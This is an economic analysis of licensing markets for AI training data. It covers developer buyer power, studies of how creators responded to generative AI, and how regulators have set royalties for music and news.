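Most training licences are not exclusive, so consider a market in which every developer can train on every article. Each developer values the Qth article at 120 − Q and announces a price it will pay per article. Authors add up the offers and write if the total covers their cost. Two developers will offer 24 each, so authors receive 48 per article and write 48 articles. To get a 49th, one developer would have to raise its offer to 25 for all of them, which would add 73 to its bill for an article worth 71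 to it. The formula is the same as before, but the efficient number of articles changes because every developer can use each one.

| Developers | Articles written | Efficient number, exclusive use | Share of possible gain lost | Efficient number, shared use | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 11% | 60 | 11% |
| 2 | 48 | 60 | 4% | 80 | 16% |
| 5 | about 55 | 60 | 1% | 100 | 21% |

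Having more buyers nearly solves the problem for commissioned work but not for shared work. Authors still gain from the extra developers, since five together pay 55, compared with 40 from one. But each developer ignores what an additional article is worth to the other four, so the shortfall grows as the works become more useful. This shortfall has little to do with concentration, so breaking up a large developer would not remove it.

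### Three other causes of a low price

Easy substitutes can produce a very low price even when the developer has no buyer power. Suppose thousands of authors could each write a suitable article at a cost of 5. Competition among them would bring the price down to 5, and the developer would buy 115 articles, the last of which would be worth exactly 5 to it. Authors might find that price insulting, but it would not be below the value of the last article, and no article worth more than its cost would go unwritten. Meta's description of training data as highly substitutable implies that much of the market looks like this.

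A single work may also be worth very little. If the Qth article were worth 20 − Q, competing developers would pay 10 for each of 10 articles, while a single buyer would pay about 7 and buy about 7. Ending the single buyer's power would raise the price by about 3, but an author comparing her fee with the 60 in the original example might think she was owed another 53. Sag's estimate that any one book or post adds approximately zero to a large model also suggests that single works have little value, at least for general text.

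In the lawsuit example, the fee depended on the creator's chance of winning in court, not on the number of developers. Such a fee should change sharply when a court rules and barely change when a new developer enters the market. Fees for commissioned work should show the opposite pattern, because the buyer needs the author's consent and labour however courts rule on training.

These causes can operate together. A local newspaper may depend on a dominant buyer for search traffic, have a legal claim that no court has tested, and publish reports that a developer could often get from a broadcaster's site. Removing Google's condition would then raise the newspaper's fee by less than its publisher hopes.

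### The Penguin Random House case

The American government has proved in court that having fewer buyers would hurt authors. Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, agreed in 2020 to buy its rival Simon & Schuster for about $2.2 billion. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger in 2021. It argued that authors would receive lower advances, the sums publishers pay before a book appears, and that fewer books would be written as a result. Its case did not rest on the price of books.

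Judge Florence Pan blocked the merger in October 2022. She accepted a market limited to books expected to sell well, which the government identified as those with advances of at least $250,000, roughly 1,200 titles a year. The merged company would have bought about 49 per cent of them. On the scale used above, the Herfindahl index would have risen from about 0.22 to 0.31. If the average markdown equals this index divided by the supply elasticity (H/ε), the merger would have widened it by about two fifths at any given elasticity.

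The case shows that a court can find harm to authors without finding harm to readers, and that a carefully defined market helps plaintiffs. Chegg and Penske failed partly because they lacked one. Such a finding also takes a lot of evidence. The publishers had to hand over contracts and internal messages, and economists on both sides used records of who had bid against whom for particular books.

The precedent fits some AI licences better than others. A publisher buys exclusive rights to a book, so when two bidders merge, the author loses a rival offer. A developer that commissions expert writing for its own use is in much the same position as the publisher. When two developers that would each have taken a non-exclusive licence merge, the author instead loses one of two fees. She may lose more money this way, but the remaining offer need not fall. A court would have to reason differently about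 that harm, and no American court has yet had to consider it.

### The data that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is in contracts. A regulator would need to know each licence's price, the number of works, the length of the term, whether the licence covers training or grounding, and whether it includes clean files or a promise not to sue. Without those details, $50 million a year for News Corp and three cents for a photograph cannot be compared. A regulator would also need to know which offers owners turned down, because a list of signed deals leaves out every case in which a low offer kept works off the market.

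With such records, the most useful comparison would be between developers that bid for the same archive at the same time. The work's value, its substitutes and the state of the law would be much the same for each, so a lower offer from a developer that controls the owner's traffic would be hard to explain except by that control. The list by Jia and colleagues allows only a crude version of this comparison, because few of its entries include an amount.

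Events with known dates would help to separate the causes of low licence fees. If fees jumped after a court ruling, legal uncertainty was holding them down. Britain's order to Google in June 2026 and the French launch of AI Overviews that July allow a similar test of Google's condition. Researchers could compare Google's payments to British and French publishers, and those publishers' traffic, before and after these events. However, Google announced its opt-out at the same time as the British order, which makes their effects harder to separate.

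For new works, the most important number is the supply elasticity. Researchers measured it for Uber drivers by varying their pay at random. A developer or publisher could do the same with writing commissions, or with offers like the $2,500 that HarperCollins made to its authors, and count how many accept at each price. Developers can also get a rough idea of what a group of works is worth to them by training a small model with and without those works and comparing the results. The Open Markets Institute wants the law to require disclosure of deal terms and pricing models. Competition authorities could also demand the results of these training tests, as the Justice Department demanded publishers' records of their bids.

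## Whether lower payment means fewer new works

Even if developers can push licence prices down, output falls only if creators make fewer works when they are paid less. In the article market, 20 articles went unwritten because the single buyer's price did not cover their cost. Many real creators would write or draw anyway, for readers, reputation or pleasure. Their willingness to work unpaid reduces the lost output but lets a single buyer take more from them. Suppose 50 of the 60 authors would write for nothing. The developer then pays nothing, because to attract the next author, whose article costs 51, it would have to pay 51 to everybody. Ten articles go unwritten and the loss is 100 instead of 400, but the 50 authors lose the 3,000 that competing developers would have paid them.

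### Three reasons to publish less

Uploads by human artists and photographers have fallen on several sites since AI image generators appeared, and Peukert bases part of his case for paying creators on these falls. The decline could have at least three causes. Creators may be uploading less because they earn less from licences, which is the response to price that monopsony theory describes. AI output may be competing for their customers or viewers. Or creators may object to developers using their work without asking, and stop publishing even though their income has not changed.

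The value lost to buyer power depends on why the number of articles changes. If AI output makes every article worth 30 less to the developer, the single buyer takes 30 articles at a price of 30. That is a quarter fewer articles than before, but the value lost to buyer power falls from 400 to 225 because the missing articles would have been worth less. If authors instead dislike developers using their work and want an extra 12 per article to accept it, the developer pays a higher price and gets fewer articles. An AI tool that halves the cost of writing lowers the price and increases the number of articles.

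| What changes | Articles bought, and price | Efficient number | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 at 40 | 60 | 400 |
| AI output makes each article worth 30 less | 30 at 30 | 45 | 225 |
| Each author wants 12 extra | 36 at 48 | 54 | 324 |
| An AI tool halves the cost of writing | 60 at 30 | 80 | 300 |

Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by counting works or looking at a price. They need to compare groups that differ in only one of the causes.

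### Photographs in a training set

In the summer of 2020 Unsplash, one of the largest free stock-photo sites, released 25,000 of its contributors' images for commercial AI training without paying the photographers. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Peukert and four colleagues, compares 8,298 users who had images in the dataset with 3,754 who qualified but had none. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterwards, the first group uploaded 37 to 40 per cent fewer new images than the second. The drop was 22 per cent for users with one image in the dataset and 45 per cent for users with several.

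In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert put the fall in new photographs at roughly 20 per cent, and he used 21.4 per cent in his simulation. If the fall were 40 per cent, the value of an unpaid exception under his formulas would drop from $79.8 billion to about $61 billion a year. That would strengthen the case for paying creators, provided that payment restores the lost photographs.

The comparison largely rules out displacement by AI images, which compete with both groups' photographs. It also does not show a response to lower pay, since nobody's fee fell. The groups differed in whether Unsplash had given their work to AI developers. Some photographers may have objected to that, while others may have taken it as a sign that their pictures would earn less in future, which is closer to a response to price.

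The evidence fits both explanations for why photographers uploaded less: worry about income and objection to AI training. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, as they would if they were worried about income. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that photographers with images in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which bars AI training. Joining could reflect an objection to AI training or a commercial interest, since photographers who hope to sell their pictures also have reason to keep them out of training sets. Esade notes that nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less.

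The reaction grew after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became widely available. Uploads to Instagram did not change, so the photographers had not moved their uploads there. They may still have taken the pictures and kept them, or sold them privately to clients. Developers then cannot use the pictures, but any clients still benefit from them.

### Art sites that let AI in

DeviantArt, an online art community, launched an image generator on 11 November 2022 and made its members' works available for AI training by default. Lin (2024) found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21 per cent fewer works, compared with artists who make physical crafts. Digital artists were more exposed than craft artists to competition from the generator, and probably more worried about training. Both changes came on the same day, so the comparison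 cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of worry about training.

The training default itself is unlikely to have caused a lasting fall. AI Business' *DeviantArt Unveils AI Image Generation, Then Backtracks* reported that DeviantArt reversed it one day later, after artists complained. In *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, the site denies ever using members' works to train its own generator or anyone else's. Artists may have stayed away because they no longer trusted the site, or because outsiders were scraping it, which DeviantArt admits happened.

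Hongxian Huang, a doctoral student at New York University, and co-authors studied how artists react to sites' policies for and against AI, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. By Peukert's account, contributions fell on a site that introduced generative AI and rose on a rival that banned it. Artists moving from one site to the other would produce this pattern even if nobody made fewer pictures. If each site received 100 pictures and the artists behind ten of the first site's pictures moved to the second, the first would receive 90 and the second 110. A researcher who compared the first site with the second would see a fall of almost a fifth, although the total was still 200.

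Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a stock-photo site that began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images made without AI fell by about 20 per cent, mostly because weaker human contributors were displaced. Variety, quality and sales on the site all rose, so buyers gained. A higher licence fee might have kept some of those contributors, but the money would have gone to pictures that customers had stopped choosing.

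The clearest test of displacement comes from Pixiv, a site for illustrators and comic artists. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* follows members who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators posted significantly less after the launch of a prominent image generator. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next. Both groups had similar reasons to object to AI training, so the difference between them suggests that illustrators posted less because of competition from AI. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations. Among illustrators who drew established characters such as Pokémon, posting fell most for those whose characters AI users copied most.

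None of these researchers varied what creators were paid. We could still learn something about the effect of pay from displacement if we knew how much income the artists had lost, but bookmarks don't measure income. If illustrators earned 40 per cent less and posted 20 per cent less, for example, their supply elasticity would be roughly one half, as long as nothing else had changed for them.

### News, writing and code

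For news, most of the evidence is about readers. Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues (2025) compared American news sites after Google launched AI Overviews with European sites that did not yet face them, and total traffic stayed about the same. When ChatGPT began to put links in its answers, news sites received more visits, though readers looked at fewer pages on each one. A publisher can lose many clicks from Google without a large change in total traffic, which also includes readers who come directly, so these results can be consistent with the steep fall in clicks described in the last section.

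Neither measure counts articles. A newspaper that loses readers might dismiss reporters a year later, run more agency copy or use AI to publish more than before. Researchers would have to count original reports to find a loss of output, then separate the effect of licence prices from that of lost advertising.

AI has directly reduced demand for writing, translation and graphic design on freelance platforms, and earnings there have fallen too. It can also make the remaining writers faster. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, AI cut the time for professional writing tasks by about 40 per cent and raised quality by nearly 20 per cent. Fewer writers can therefore produce more texts. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so the loss of work and the gains in productivity have probably both grown.

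Developers' needs from new texts are also changing. Peukert reviews studies of creative work in which some people who used AI produced works less like anything that already existed, while the average work became less novel. Counting works would not show this fall in average novelty.

Models that reproduce books seem to be a minor cause of lost book sales. Extracting the first Harry Potter novel from a model takes at least 17 minutes, about $30 and technical skill, while a used copy costs less than $2. Books that people write with AI, and AI answers that make a book unnecessary, are a greater threat to sales.

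Several teams of researchers have documented a marked drop in activity on Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT. Programmers took their questions to a chatbot instead. A cut in pay cannot be the reason, because the volunteers who answered questions had never been paid. Where the chatbot answers well, the person asking loses nothing, but nobody else can read the exchange and later models cannot be trained on it. Paying Stack Overflow more for its archive would not by itself bring the questions back.

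Fewer posts need not mean a worse collection. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) models people who contribute to a shared resource but are tempted to leave the work to others. An AI trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, which gives people more reason to make the contributions that take more effort. In the model, this raises overall quality. The theory could be tested by checking whether the questions people still answer on Stack Overflow have become harder.

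Open-source code raises the same difficulty. AI developers have mostly not paid for it, so a fall in contributions could not be a response to a lower licence price. The amount of code is also a poor measure of a project's health. Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that AI assistants shift software developers' effort towards coding and away from project management, so a project could receive more code while fewer people review it.

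### Lower prices with more work

Prices can fall without reducing output. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied China's leading platform for commissioning art before and after an advanced image generator leaked without warning. They report that average prices fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent.

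Those figures fit together if they are changes in logarithms, which this kind of statistical analysis often produces. On that reading, prices roughly halved, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about three quarters. The figures cannot all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 per cent lower price with 121 per cent more orders would leave revenue about a fifth lower. Either way, clients bought much more art at a much lower price, and artists already on the platform kept most of the market. This resembles the case in which an AI tool halves the cost of writing.

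Estimates of the sales that music, films and books lost to digital piracy range from nothing to 64 per cent, and some researchers found gains. The number of new works still grew enormously because digitisation made them much cheaper to make and distribute. Creators could earn less from each work and still produce more.

Neither episode shows that pay is irrelevant, since creators might have produced even more works with better pay. In the article market with halved costs, the single buyer buys 60 articles, up from 40, and 20 worthwhile ones still go unwritten.

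### How creators respond to money

The best evidence on how pay affects creative work comes from outside AI. Towse (1996) found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. Giorcelli and Moser (2020) studied Italy after Napoleon brought French copyright law to some parts of it but not others. The number and quality of new operas rose substantially where composers gained copyright, and the other parts show roughly what would have happened without it. But copyright gave composers control over their operas as well as income, so the study does not isolate the effect of pay.

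The longer copyright terms discussed earlier brought almost no new work, but the extra royalties come too late to show how authors respond to money. Under the American act of 1998, if an author lives for 30 years after finishing a book, the first extra royalty arrives 80 years after she finished it. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar paid in 80 years is worth two cents today. The weak response to these laws is therefore consistent with the success of the Italian ones.

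Whether a training fee resembles the Italian reform or the American one depends on how much it adds to a creator's income, and when. Let s be the share of her income that comes from training licences and ε her supply elasticity. If those fees fall by x per cent, her income falls by s × x per cent, and she makes about

ε × s × x per cent fewer works.

If a novelist has an elasticity of 1 and earns 5 per cent of her income from training licences, halving the fees would reduce her output by 2.5 per cent. If an expert with the same elasticity writes training data to order and has no other buyers, all of the expert's income comes from training data (s = 1), and halving the fee would halve output. The article market example assumed authors of the second kind. Most working novelists, photographers and reporters are, for now, much closer to the first. A fee of a few cents per picture will not change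 how many pictures a photographer takes.

The falls in uploads are also limited evidence about the effect of fees. If training income was close to zero before and after, a drop of 20 or 40 per cent must have another cause, such as lost customers or anger. A payment might compensate for either, but only if it were far larger than the fees developers have withheld.

Paying volunteers could even lead them to contribute less. Psychologists and economists have found that money can weaken the wish to help, mostly in studies of volunteering, civic duty and blood donation. Peukert thinks Towse's result shows that artists are different. That may be true of professionals, but less so of volunteers who answer strangers' programming questions.

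### What models lose

A missing work deprives readers and also leaves less material for training models. Fagan is mainly concerned with the loss of training material, and his test for licensing is whether owners would withdraw valuable works. He worries more that people will block crawlers or put up paywalls than that they will stop writing.

He sorts works by how likely this is. Universities, governments and large newspapers have their own reasons to keep publishing openly, so paying them would mostly move money without producing more work. Small specialist sites that depend on visitors are at risk. His example is Gearspace, a forum where audio engineers have built up decades of technical advice. If it closed itself to crawlers, a model that helps with sound recording might lose knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. He would only monitor a middle group of sources whose finances have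 begun to change. He wants the sites at risk to have a standard licence with a right to opt out.

Sites almost certainly have reason to restrict access to their pages. A decade ago Google copied about two pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher. By late 2024 it copied 18 per visitor, OpenAI 1,500 and Anthropic 60,000. Several large sites now block Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used, and sites that put up paywalls rarely remove them.

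Fagan gives good reasons to expect damage in narrow subjects, but he does not measure it. He argues that the New York Times blocks crawlers to strengthen its bargaining position, not because it is struggling. This distinction is less useful to a developer than to a regulator, because a model trained without the articles lacks the same information either way. The Times can at least negotiate a deal, though, as it did with Amazon.

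Jia and Nagaraj (2025) found that language models gave systematically better answers about copyrighted books that were in their training data than about ones that were not. A model therefore loses knowledge of a particular book when that book is missing, but it may lose very little else, given the diminishing returns to data. Smaller datasets chosen for one purpose can matter much more. Zhao and colleagues (2024) adapted 310 models to particular tasks using modest amounts of data, and most of them beat GPT-4, a leading general model of the time, on many of those tasks.

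How fast old data loses value depends on the subject. The rapid decay in the news-recommendation experiment mentioned earlier is a poor guide to other works, because data on readers' clicks goes out of date much faster than an article about bridge design. Literature and research also lose value slowly. For recent events, a developer can keep the old model and rely on grounding, but a reporter must still have covered those events.

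Developers can also train on model-generated text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that quality can break down when models learn from the output of earlier models, which they call "model collapse". The danger is greatest when generated text repeatedly replaces human work. It is smaller when a developer keeps its archive of human work and adds generated material to it, especially in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answers. Machine-written pages that enter a web crawl unnoticed may be a harder problem, and Fagan expects their share to rise as better sites close.

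Generated data can therefore probably replace many missing exercises and explanations, but not facts that nobody has recorded. If lower pay reduces the supply of exercises and explanations, models may lose almost nothing, but if it reduces local court reporting, they lose facts that no amount of computing can recover. Nobody has measured how important fresh works are, so the 0.5 that Peukert's simulation uses is only a benchmark.

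### An experiment that would separate the causes

A stock-photo site could settle much of the argument by assigning contributors at random to four groups. It would keep the first group's pictures out of training and license the other three groups' pictures, paying the second group nothing, the third a small fee for each new picture and the fourth twice that fee. All four groups would face the same AI competition. If the first group uploaded 100 pictures per person and the second 75, unpaid use would have reduced uploads by 25 pictures per person. If the third and fourth groups uploaded 80 and 85, each increase in the fee would add five pictures, and at that rate it would take a fee five times the small one to bring uploads back to 100.

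The site would have to promise the fees for several years, because a photographer will not buy equipment for a payment that may stop next month. Researchers would also need to follow contributors to other sites, so they don't mistake a move for a fall in output. They would need to report results for professionals and amateurs separately, because an average could hide a strong response among the people whose pictures are hardest to replace.

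Without an experiment, researchers could study changes that have already happened. Peukert suggests Spotify's new rules for paying musicians, adjustments to YouTube's revenue sharing, and grant programmes that became more or less generous. In each case, some creators' pay rose while others' fell. Collecting societies could release anonymous records of what they paid each member, which researchers could match to tax data and to the works each member later published. For news, researchers should compare the number of original reports at publishers with and without licensing deals, matching publishers by size because developers have mostly signed deals with large ones.

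Developers could supply the other half of the answer. They know how often they retrain and which subjects go out of date first, and they could apply the training test described in the last section to the past year's new works in a field, both with and without web access. They should leave out the works that would not have been made at lower pay, rather than a random sample. Losing the tenth of photographs that professionals took on assignment could leave gaps that the remaining pictures do not fill, even if losing a random tenth would do no harm.

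## Whether an authority can set the right price

Regulators have set prices for creative works for more than a century, and American music has the longest record. US law has given songwriters a royalty on recordings since 1909, and a panel of judges revises the rate that internet radio pays for recordings every five years. For news, Australia and Canada instead used the threat of arbitration to push platforms into deals. An authority that set prices for AI training would face many of the same difficulties with less evidence.

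### Two cents a song

Congress set the first rate in the Copyright Act of 1909, at two cents per song for each copy, and it stayed there until a new act took effect in 1978. Consumer prices rose about sevenfold over that period, so the royalty lost roughly six sevenths of its value without anyone deciding to cut it. Songwriters could not hold out for more, because the licence was compulsory.

A compulsory rate that isn't updated can do more damage than a dominant buyer. Suppose an authority sets the correct rate of 60 in the article market, but doesn't change it when every cost and value doubles. The rate is then worth 30 in the original money. Authors write 30 articles, compared with 40 for the single buyer, and the loss is 900 instead of 400.

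Regular reviews did not solve the problem. The song rate stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022, while consumer prices rose by nearly half, according to Missing Link Music's *Breaking the Ice*. The rate now follows inflation. The formula multiplies a base of 12 cents by the current price index and divides the result by 298.012, the index published in November 2022 (Copyright Royalty Judges, 2025). The rate is 13.1 cents this year. The latest index is 337.511, so the rate for 2027 is 13.6 cents, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

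Indexing the royalty to inflation preserves its purchasing power, but it does not correct a wrong starting rate or account for changes in the cost of making the work. In the earlier case where an AI tool halves the cost of writing, the efficient outcome is 80 articles at a price of 40. If the authority kept its rate at 60 in real terms, the market would produce only 60 articles, the same number as with a single buyer.

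### A percentage of what?

Streaming services pay songwriters and their publishers a share of revenue. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) gives the headline rate as 15.3 per cent in 2026 and 15.35 per cent in 2027. Other rules protect songwriters and publishers if a service reports little revenue. For a standard subscription, the service must also compare this share with an amount calculated from its payments to record labels and its number of subscribers, and one part of the royalty cannot fall below 60 cents per subscriber.

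Those rates came from a settlement in 2022. Spotify had opened at 10.5 per cent and the publishers at 20, and the settlement set rates from 15.1 to 15.35 per cent, close to the midpoint of 15.25. That may be a coincidence, but parties who expect to meet in the middle have an incentive to start far apart. For 2028 to 2032 the publishers again want 20 per cent, or one of three other measures if it yields more. Amazon wants 13.4 per cent, and four other services want to keep the 2027 rates. The publishers also argue that songwriters should get at least 40 per cent of what labels and artists get, because labels negotiate freely, but this argument works only if the labels' own price is competitive.

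Defining revenue has caused as much trouble as setting the percentage. Spotify added audiobooks to its music subscription and began paying the bundle rate, which has a minimum of 33 cents per subscriber instead of 60. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects these royalties, sued. Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) reported in September that Spotify's victory on the bundle stood for now, but the case was not over. An AI royalty based on revenue would raise the same dispute when AI is built into other products.

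### What a willing buyer would pay

An internet radio station that chooses the songs for its listeners can play any recording without asking the label, as long as it pays the statutory rate. Congress told the Copyright Royalty Judges to set the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed if there were no statutory licence. Nobody can observe that market, and the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2021) explains how the judges work from deals in a similar one instead.

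The judges' main comparison is with on-demand services such as Spotify, where labels can refuse a licence. But prices there reflect the labels' market power. Sony, Universal and Warner each own so much music that a service needs all three to survive. The judges call each a "must have" licensor and found that three such licensors can push prices higher than a single monopolist would.

Suppose a service attracts 120 listeners when it pays no royalty and loses one listener for each unit of royalty it pays per listener. A company that owned all the music would charge 60 per listener, leaving 60 listeners, and collect 3,600. If three labels each own a third of the music and the service needs all three, each label ignores the income the other two lose when it raises its own fee. Each ends up charging 30, so the service pays 90 per listener and keeps only 30 listeners, and the labels collect 2,700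 in total. Universal relied on the same logic when it told the Justice Department that merging with its rival EMI would lower prices.

The judges estimated a price without this power by looking at "steering". A radio service can play more songs from a label that gives it a discount, so labels have a reason to undercut one another. For the 2016 subscription rate, the judges took 12 per cent off the price implied by on-demand deals. They compared the result with a contract between the radio service Pandora and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and chose 0.22 cents per play from the range between the two. For free services they used two radio contracts, one with Warner and one with Merlin, and chose 0.17 cents.

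| Licence | Rate over time |
|---|---|
| Songs on discs and downloads, per copy | 2 cents (1909–1977), 9.1 cents (2006–2022), 13.1 cents (2026), 13.6 cents (2027) |
| Songs on streaming services, share of revenue | 15.1% (2023), 15.3% (2026), 15.35% (2027) |
| Recordings on subscription internet radio, per play | 0.22 cents (2016), 0.26 cents (2021) |
| Recordings on free internet radio, per play | 0.17 cents (2016), 0.21 cents (2021), 0.28 cents (2026, commercial broadcasters) |

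The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) sets the broadcasters' rate, which rises to 0.32 cents by 2030.

A federal appeals court upheld the judges' approach in 2018, but it is hard to know whether their figures were right. The statutory licence affected the radio services' contracts with Warner and Merlin, because either side could fall back on the legal rate if talks failed. Market power also changes over time. In the case over the 2021 rates, SoundExchange, which collects for labels and performers, argued that Spotify had become strong enough to offset the labels' power, and the services denied it. The judges had also noticed that services agreed to pay the big labels more than independents, but in 2016 they lacked the evidence to set separate rates.

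Setting rates this way takes a great deal of evidence and time. The hearing for the 2021 rates involved 33 live witnesses and more than 900,000 pages of documents. The final rates appeared in October 2021, almost ten months after the period they covered began, partly because of the pandemic. For the period that began in January 2026, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Digital Performance* docket shows that the judges were still scheduling further closing arguments on 13 January. The participants listed include labels, broadcasters and performers' unions, but no organisation of listeners, who pay part of the royalty through subscriptions and adverts.

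### Correcting for a strong buyer

In AI licensing, an authority might have to adjust prices upwards, because some of the deals it would copy involve a dominant buyer. The appeals court's reasoning allows for this, since the court accepted that a buyer or seller coerced by overwhelming market power is not a willing one.

Correcting the price takes more than an estimate of the markdown. Suppose an authority knows that a single developer pays 40 per article and that the supply elasticity is 1. It can use the formula from the first section to calculate that the last article is worth 80 to the developer. The competitive price lies between 40 and 80, depending on how quickly the value of further articles falls. It is 60 in the article market, but it would be 80 if every further article were also worth 80, and barely above 40 if the developer had almost no use for a 41st article.

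Existing AI deals are also poor benchmarks, because most amounts are secret and one fee may cover several things. Judges who set music royalties can at least read the contracts that the parties put into evidence.

### An arbitrator who never sat

Australia's News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code of 2021 did not set a price. It let the treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news businesses. If talks failed, a panel would pick one side's final offer, the method that Jensen recommends for AI. (The panel could adjust an offer only if both would seriously harm consumers or the supply of news.)

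The treasurer never designated a platform. Google and Meta signed contracts to avoid designation, more than 30 of them by late 2022, according to the Australian Treasury. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator while it designed the code, put their value at over A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential and no panel ever chose between two offers, so the code provides no evidence of how accurate arbitrated prices are. The platforms also chose whom to pay. Meta declined to sign with the public broadcaster SBS or the academic news site The Conversation, and neither could make it negotiate.

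In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its contracts, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta, but the code applied only to platforms that carried news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, traces the problem to Meta's discovery that it could avoid paying by carrying no news. Meta had already blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, while parliament was debating the code.

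Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there that August and paid nothing under the act. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective in return for an exemption from arbitration. The collective divides the money mainly by how many journalists each outlet employs, which gives outlets a reason to hire more reporters and produce more. Confidential lump sums may not do this. However, Google negotiated the total with the government, and it wasn't based on an estimate of what news was worth to Google.

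Meta's response in both countries showed the weakness of Jensen's scheme, which is that an arbitrator cannot make a platform buy something it would rather do without. Training differs from news links in that a developer cannot easily remove a work from a model already trained on it. But a developer can still refuse to use new works, or to use works for grounding, as Meta did with news.

### A levy instead of an arbitrator

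Australia's successor law, the News Bargaining Incentive, closes that exit by taxing large search and social media platforms whether or not they carry news. It passed on 20 August 2026 and, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News Bargaining Incentive* guidance, has been in force since 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. It covers platforms with more than A$250 million in local digital advertising revenue, which Reuters' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026) identified as those of Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. Sources disagree on the rate. Reuters gave 2.5 per cent, but Maguire (2026), in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, gives 2.75 per cent. IBFD, a tax research organisation, also gives 2.75 per cent as the final rate, up from 2.25 per cent in the draft and then 2.5.

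A platform can cancel the levy by signing deals with at least eight publishers. Each dollar it pays a large publisher takes $1.50 off the levy, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one takes off $2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the levy.

A platform that owed A$100 million could cancel the bill with deals worth about A$67 million with large publishers, or A$50 million spread among small ones. Payments to any one large publisher beyond A$16.7 million would not reduce the bill further. The law therefore puts a rough price on refusing to pay for news, but that price depends on advertising revenue, not on what an article costs to produce or adds to the platform. An authority needs very little information to administer such a rule, although whether the rule pays for the right amount of journalism is largely luck.

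The law does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), so OpenAI owes nothing under it for using Australian articles in its answers.

In Europe, the law limits what an authority can price. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy have given regulators or ministries a role in setting fair payment for news, drawing in part on the Australian model. The EU's highest court recently upheld the Italian version but ruled that it applies only when a platform uses articles in a way that the law protects. It is unclear whether an AI answer that puts the facts in different words counts as such a use. If it does not, the regulator cannot set a price for it, however good its information.

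### What an authority would need to know

Peukert says that to set a training royalty, an authority would have to know how much additional works increase the value of AI, how much that value depends on new material, and what it costs to create more works. He thinks reliable evidence on all three is scarce.

The best evidence on the value of extra works comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers give them more data. They show diminishing returns, but the size of the gain depends on the model, the task and the training method, and it is not measured in dollars. Peukert suggests controlled competitions in which every firm trains with and without the same data, to make the results comparable. The rules would need some care, because a developer that expects the result to set its royalty has an incentive to show that the data hardly mattered. Publishers cannot train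 a frontier model to check a developer's result, whereas in the music hearings each side's economists can challenge the other's figures.

Freshness matters more for news than for novels, so a single rate for all works will be wrong for some. At the 1.5 per cent a month that Peukert's simulation assumes, data lose about 60 per cent of their usefulness over a five-year period like those in the music licences. If the true rate were 3 per cent, creators would have to supply twice as many new works to keep the stock equally fresh. Peukert suggests estimating the rate by watching how models' accuracy changes after a major news event or the closure of a platform.

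Studies of creators mostly report average earnings, but an authority needs to know what payment would get one more work made. Peukert argues that modest royalties may be enough if costs rise steeply, and that much higher ones might be needed if costs are flat or falling. The article market suggests the opposite. If each further article cost 3 more to write than the last, rather than 1 more, raising the price by 3 would bring one extra article instead of three.

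These quantities also change while a rate is in force. Suppose a royalty of 6 per cent of AI sales pays for the right number of new works. If sales triple in two years and the cost of creating works stays the same, 2 per cent would be enough. An authority that reviewed the rate every five years would collect too much for most of that time.

### When it is better to err on the high side

Since an authority will get the rate wrong, it matters which mistake costs more. In Peukert's model, the best royalty is the lowest one that pays for enough new works to keep the data fresh. If the authority sets it too high by ε, he puts the loss at approximately

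(A²/2B) × |g″| × ε².

A is what users will pay for AI at full freshness, B is the slope of their demand, and g″ measures how sharply the damage accelerates as the rate rises. If the rate is slightly too high, the loss is very small and grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If the rate is too low, creators make fewer works than the data require, and the loss grows in proportion to the error. He therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side.

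The formula omits a loss proportional to ε, which arises when the royalty is above the threshold. The threshold is a corner, so any royalty above it immediately adds overhead and raises the price of AI. A loss that depends only on the square of the error would be correct near the top of a smooth curve, where a small step in either direction changes almost nothing.

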